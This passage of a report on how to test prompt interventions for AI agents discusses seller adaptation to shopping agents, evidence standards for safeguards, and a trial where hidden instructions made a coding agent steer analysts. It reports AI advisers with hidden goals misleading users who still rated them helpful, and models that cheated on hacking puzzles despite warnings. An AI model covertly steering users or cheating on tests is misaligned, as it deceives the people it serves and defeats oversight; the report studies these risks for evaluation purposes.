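The full dataset had about 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 and 5.0 million from after it. Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini select or pass on each product in a large random sample. They kept equal numbers of each decision and trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict the decisions. For each period they trained one version with the text and one without. The main estimate comes from about 19,900 listings not used in training.

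The older listings held 0.645 bits of usable information out of a maximum of 1 bit, so the amount could rise by at most 0.355 bits. It rose by 0.143 bits, about 40% of the possible increase. This is roughly equivalent to the model's probability for the actual decision rising from 78% to 86%.

### Ruling out other explanations for the rise

Drug labels are a useful comparison because they follow official templates, which leave their writers little freedom to adapt them to AI systems. The same analysis found a change of 0.003 bits in drug labels, which is indistinguishable from zero. This counts against a general drift over time or a fault in the method as alternative explanations.

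The other comparison tests whether sellers had let AI rewrite their text. Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini rewrite the older listings to attract more clicks and sales while staying truthful. This raised usable information by only 0.019 bits. Software for detecting AI-written text also classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly written by AI. The rewriting test used one model and one set of prompts, so it can't represent every tool that sellers use, but the results make this explanation less likely.

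The human study tested whether listings had become more informative for people too. Of 689 people recruited online, 525 passed a check on their answers. Each saw up to 20 listings, half from each period, and chose whether the product appealed to them. They then estimated how likely it was that a guesser who had seen the listing and a few facts about them would predict that choice. By this measure, the newer listings held 0.015 fewer bits of information than the older ones (95% interval for the change, −0.044 to 0.014).

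The result suggests that the listings changed little for people, but the two measures aren't equivalent, because the figure for machines comes from a model's actual predictions and the one for people from their own guesses about how predictable they are.

Another problem is that the data company supplied the older and newer listings as separate files. If it selected them differently, that alone could produce a jump at the dividing date. In the sample, no older listing has more than 56 reviews, but one newer listing has 14,068, although older products have had longer to collect reviews. Adjusting for price, reviews, ratings and discounts lowers the estimate only to 0.117 bits, but this can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

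This objection applies less to the pattern within the newer file. Compared with the summer of 2022, usable information was 0.110 bits higher in early 2023, 0.054 higher in early 2024 and 0.120 higher in early 2025. The second rise came after OpenAI released ChatGPT Search, which could read live listings, in October 2024, so its timing fits adaptation to AI agents. The first rise fits less well, because ChatGPT could not yet browse the shop.

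The study measures changes in listings and uses GPT-5-mini's decisions as a stand-in for deployed agents' purchases, which it doesn't observe. It also has no data on what sellers intended. More usable information doesn't necessarily mean that agents choose a product more often. For example, the word "junk" made GPT-5-mini's decisions easier to predict, often because they were rejections. Some of the added information may be honest detail that helps an agent choose well.

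### How sellers could undo an intervention

The Etsy study makes it plausible that sellers will change their pages as AI agents become more common, which would affect any intervention that relies on them. Suppose an operator tells its agent to favour products with a customer-satisfaction label. In the test, the label is on the better of two products 80% of the time, and the agent picks the labelled product 95% of the time. The agent then buys the better product in 77% of runs (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2).

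Sellers of worse products notice that labels attract agents and add their own. A year later, the label is on the better product in only 30% of pairs. The agent still follows the label 95% of the time, but now buys the better product in only 32% of runs (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7), compared with 50% if it chose at random. Repeating the original test would not reveal the problem, because its pages still have the old labels.

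Sellers have more reason to adapt when many agents follow the same cue, so a result that is accurate in a small trial may stop being true once every agent uses the intervention. An operator can prepare for this by including test pages where the cue favours the worst product, and by taking new pages from live shops each time the trial is repeated. Instructions that rely on facts the agent can check, such as price per gram, should be harder to exploit than ones that rely on a seller's description.

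### Trials in live use

The most direct check is a randomised trial on real orders. An operator could add the new instruction to a random half of incoming requests and compare what users paid, how many products they returned and how often they had to correct the agent. The trial would include the long tasks, conflicting goals and crowded pages that laboratory tests leave out, and would reduce the problem of agents recognising a test.

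All the agent experiments described so far used test tasks, even those run on real websites, so they don't directly estimate how a cue affects the work agents do for customers. Companies can test this on their own products without publishing the results, so the lack of public figures is weak evidence of how often anyone has tried.

Some interventions would need new wording before a live trial. For example, the severe instruction in the hacking puzzles opens by telling the model that "this evaluation is monitored for integrity". That would be false for an ordinary customer's request, and the instruction might work less well without it.

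The operator also needs to continue a live trial after adopting the intervention. If the agent handles a random 5% of requests without the new instruction, the operator can keep comparing the two groups as models and sellers change. The comparison shows whether the instruction still helps on current pages. It can't show whether sellers have adapted in ways that make purchases worse in both groups, so the operator should also track the quality of purchases against a fixed standard.

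## How much evidence is enough to rely on an intervention

Few operators can test every line they add to a prompt with placebo cues, ten wordings and a live trial. How much evidence an intervention needs depends mainly on what happens if it fails.

### Three levels of reliance

Some interventions are conveniences. If a line asking an agent for shorter order summaries stops working, the user reads a few more words. Others have money or time at stake. If the line about unit prices in the coffee test stopped working, offices would overpay. An intervention is a safeguard if people rely on it to prevent serious harm, as when a clinic instructs its agent never to send patients' records to anyone outside.

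The same instruction can belong to different levels. An instruction not to send records outside the clinic is a convenience if the clinic's software blocks outgoing records anyway, because an agent that ignores it will still fail to send them. If nothing else would stop the records from leaving, the instruction is a safeguard.

The table gives the minimum amount of evidence for each level. The levels and amounts are a proposal, not an established standard. The last column shows whether each requirement has a published source.

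| Requirement | Convenience | Money or time at stake | Safeguard | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered hypotheses | A dated note of the expected result | A plan registered before the main test | A public plan that also fixes the acceptable number of failures | Published guidance |
| Held-out scenarios (kept out of the design work) | About 20, which someone reads through | Enough to detect the smallest useful gain | Enough to put a limit on the failure rate | Published guidance |
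| Outside repetition | A trial by one colleague | A repeat by people who did not design the intervention | A repeat by an independent team that also tries to defeat the safeguard | Published guidance |
| Simpler alternatives | No added line | No added line, a placebo and a plain instruction | A plain instruction and a hard restriction | Proposal |
| Monitoring after release | Occasional spot checks | Measured outcomes, with a small random group that doesn't get the intervention | A record of every known failure, with no unprotected group | Published argument; details proposed |
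| Date for retesting | At each change of model | At each change of model and every three months | Before each change of model takes effect, and every month | Proposal |

Withholding the intervention from a random group is acceptable when the system deals with coffee but not when it deals with patients' records, because the clinic would leave some patients unprotected to collect data.

### Registration, held-out scenarios and outside repetition

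Guidance on testing language models is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until March 31, 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice. Evaluators write down a hypothesis, and they also review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. For the coffee line, the operator would record the scenarios, the four versions of the prompt, the 5-point threshold and the rule for empty carts. Preregistration lets readers see which results the researchers had planned to look for, though it doesn't make a test good.

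NAAIMES also advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of scenarios and report results from another, and calls mixing the two sets one of the most common and serious mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five scenarios for exploration, 70–80% of the total for adjusting the prompt and 20–30% for the final test. That could leave the final test too small. The coffee test needed about 70 scenarios to detect a gain of 5 points, so if the final test gets 30% of the scenarios, the operator would have to collect more than 230 in total. It makes more sense to set the size of the final test first and use the remaining scenarios to adjust the prompt.

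*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams repeat the same test on other model families and later versions. This is more informative than rerunning the original code on the original model, which would mainly catch mistakes. An outside team that also writes its own scenarios can find out whether the original ones happened to suit the intervention.

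Nobody can repeat a test from an incomplete description. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social scientists that *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces, starts with what the researchers used language models for. If they used models for different purposes, they fill in the relevant sections separately for each. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) includes a checklist, inspired by one for clinical trials, that separates what researchers must report from what they should. NAAIMES adds the company that hosts the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts. A report on an intervention should also include every wording that the team tried and dropped.

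### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A researcher can complete every item on a checklist and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the coffee agent sometimes leaves the cart empty because it makes formatting errors, and the new line reduces those errors. Best-value purchases would rise even though the agent is no better at comparing prices.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 standardised tests of language models from papers at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared models with people, and fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks.

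These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers scoring the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers few, if any, experiments on nudges, but it is still relevant because researchers often measure interventions with the kind of tests it examines, such as the science questions in the politeness experiment. Bean and colleagues recommend checking how much format requirements affect the score, which would catch a problem like the coffee agent's.

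The standard of evidence is becoming partly a legal matter. NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the coffee line, an evaluation would have to show that the line caused the gain in the test, that the gain would also appear in real shops, and that someone else could get the same result.

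### The Anthropic trial

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, shows what registration adds. In the trial, 50 professional analysts received a data set about an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with a coding agent, Claude Code, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. Before making a recommendation, they faced four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

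For each of these decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. On the four decisions, the analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team had registered four questions:

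| Registered question | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option do analysts choose on the four decisions? | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Which final recommendation do they make? | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Do they recommend a policy that conflicts with their own estimate? | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Do they abandon a side they had already taken? | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% are two measures of the same result. If analysts choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the other, the difference is 72 points.

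Herdağdelen and colleagues also found that which way the agent leaned on the four decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that steering the steps of an analysis also steers its conclusion, but the finding is exploratory and needs confirmation in a new sample. The registered test of the agent's direct influence on the recommendation gave a result that could be due to chance. Without a registered plan, the team could have presented the 82% as the main finding and left out the weaker result.

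KIberblick reports that the team registered its plan after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced it. The 72-point effect is too large to come from a favourable choice of analysis, so the late registration hardly matters here, though it would for a barely significant result.

### How an influence on an agent reaches a person

The trial shows that a person who reviews an agent's work can pass on an influence without noticing. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Because the trial tested people, it isn't evidence about how to change an agent's behaviour.

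Suppose a seller's cue makes an agent recommend the seller's product in 80% of cases instead of 50%, and buyers follow the agent 86% of the time, as the analysts did. The product's share of sales then rises from 50% to about 72% (0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 14%), so human approval removes only about a quarter of the cue's effect. Real buyers may resist more, because they know their own tastes, whereas the analysts were new to farming and the agent was instructed to argue for one side. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat a safeguard as a convenience just because a person approves the agent's actions.

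Both options in the trial were defensible, so it couldn't show that following the agent did harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that could, because one option in each decision was designed to be the best. The 233 participants made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. AI advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. In those decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called the misleading advisers helpful, so an operator can't rely on user ratings to detect a failing intervention.

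An agent can influence people even when nobody has told it which side to argue. KIberblick reports that an agent without an assigned lean picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so analysts who use the same model may all be pushed towards the same options. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view first. Both ideas are sensible, but they are also behavioural interventions and need to be tested. The Behavioural Insights Team's reflective chatbot seemed sensible too, but it didn't significantly reduce the hotel bias.

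### How many clean runs a safeguard needs

An operator who wants to rely on a safeguard has to know how often it might fail. Suppose an agent goes through *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This matches Kaur's figures of about 300 clean runs for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

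A single failure raises the requirement considerably:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |

The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. Someone who plans 3,000 runs, sees a failure and carries on to 4,750 has had two chances to pass, so the true confidence is below 95%.

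A good safeguard can also fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure is only 22%. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A good safeguard would be more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few failures, but such a test costs more to run.

If the 3,000 runs are 300 scenarios run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect makes them equivalent to about 810 independent runs. The upper bound is then about 0.37% instead of 0.1%.

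The bound applies only to the model and the kinds of situation tested. If one page design in 1,000 defeats an instruction, ordinary browsing will rarely trigger the failure, but an attacker who finds that design can use it every time. So the outside team has to look for ways to defeat a safeguard as well as repeat the original test.

Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high, since an agent that handles 100,000 requests a month could fail 100 times a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. Few operators could afford that, and they would have to repeat the runs after a change of model. For harms serious enough to require such a low rate, a hard restriction is usually better than any prompt wording.

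### How the main studies score

The next table scores eight studies against seven criteria. Random assignment includes designs that run every version of the prompt or page on the same tasks, because then nobody chooses which tasks get the cue. "Partly" under varied wording means a study tried several cues or messages, but only one wording of each.

| Study | Random assignment | Varied wording | Several model families | Human baseline | Benefit measured | Outside repetition | Real use |
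|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket game | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | No |
| Online shop with edited pages | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | None known | No |
| Simulated supermarket | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | None known | No |
| Honesty messages for die rolls | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | None known | No |
| Rewriting of biased questions | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | None known | No |
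| Politeness | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | None known | No |
| Instructions against cheating | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | None known | No |
| Etsy listings | No | Not applicable | No | Yes | No | None known | Partly |

The supermarket study gets "Partly" for its human baseline because its design comes from an earlier experiment on people. The honesty study also gets "Partly" for its human baseline because people received similar requests to cheat, but the comparison with people did not cover the messages. The Etsy study gets "Partly" for real use because the listings were real but the purchase decisions were simulated.

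Adding up the scores would be misleading because different claims depend on different criteria. The lack of a human baseline seriously weakens a claim that agents are easier to sway than people, but it doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to know whether an instruction reduces cheating. Without random assignment, as with the Etsy listings, the cause of a change remains uncertain however well the study scores on the other criteria.

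The outside repetition column shows few if any repeats by independent teams, though there is some related evidence. The follow-up to the supermarket experiment shared some researchers with the original and tested a different kind of model. Separate teams ran the basket game and supermarket experiments, and many models followed defaults in both. This makes it more likely that defaults influence models in general, but it doesn't confirm the size of the effect in either experiment.

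None of the eight studies alone provides enough evidence to rely on an intervention when money is at stake. An operator could take a promising intervention from one of them, but would have to test it on held-out scenarios, repeat the tests and monitor it in use. The evidence is even further from what would be needed to rely on an intervention as a safeguard. The severe instruction in the hacking puzzles had one of the largest benefits of any wording tested, but models given it still tried to cheat on about 9% of the puzzles.

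### The dispute over behavioural evidence

A clean test shows what an agent did, but not how. Cherep and colleagues argue in their position paper that researchers should study agents through their behaviour, like other behaving systems, because two agents with the same score can work in different ways.

Changing the test conditions can reveal differences between systems that standard tests don't detect. In one example from robotics, a very simple controller that moved a robot in a fixed rhythm did about as well on standard walking tasks as controllers that had learned from experience. When the robot's sensors became unreliable, the learned controllers got much worse, but the simple one kept working because it didn't use the sensors. Researchers could see this without looking inside any of the controllers.

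Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that behaviour alone can't show which process produced it, because different mechanisms can produce the same output and a test observes only the output. In one experiment he describes, adding an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems lowered models' scores by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions, a weakness that couldn't be seen in the original scores. Asking a model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, a professor's suggested answer influenced models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

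The two positions are closer than they look. Konigsberg mainly objects to claims that a model reasons or understands, and an operator rarely needs to make such claims. He accepts that behavioural tests can show whether a system performs reliably in the conditions tested. He also counts the effects of changing the input as evidence about the process, and changing the input is a large part of what Cherep and colleagues mean by a behavioural test. They regard research on models' internals as complementary, though they think its findings are hard to turn into predictions about behaviour in new settings.

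The remaining disagreement matters when an agent meets conditions that nobody tested. Suppose the coffee agent passes every test after the operator adds the line about unit prices. It may be comparing prices per gram or just buying the largest bag, which is usually the best value. Following Cherep and colleagues, the operator would add pages where a sale makes a small bag the best value, and an agent that buys the largest bag would fail on them.

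Konigsberg's argument implies that even if the agent passes the test on the new pages, there are still other explanations for its success. For example, it might look for a printed unit price and fail in shops that don't show one. Each further test rules out an explanation that someone has thought of, but there may always be another.

Relying on behavioural tests alone is tolerable when the intervention is a convenience or when only money or time is at stake. If the agent buys the wrong coffee in an unfamiliar shop, monitoring can reveal the problem and the loss is small. With a safeguard, the first failure in an untested situation may be the harm it was meant to prevent, so evidence about how the agent reaches its decisions would be much more valuable. However, Konigsberg agrees that methods for examining models' internals aren't yet mature enough to replace behavioural tests. A hard restriction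 avoids much of the difficulty, because software that blocks outgoing records works the same way whatever process led the agent to try to send them.
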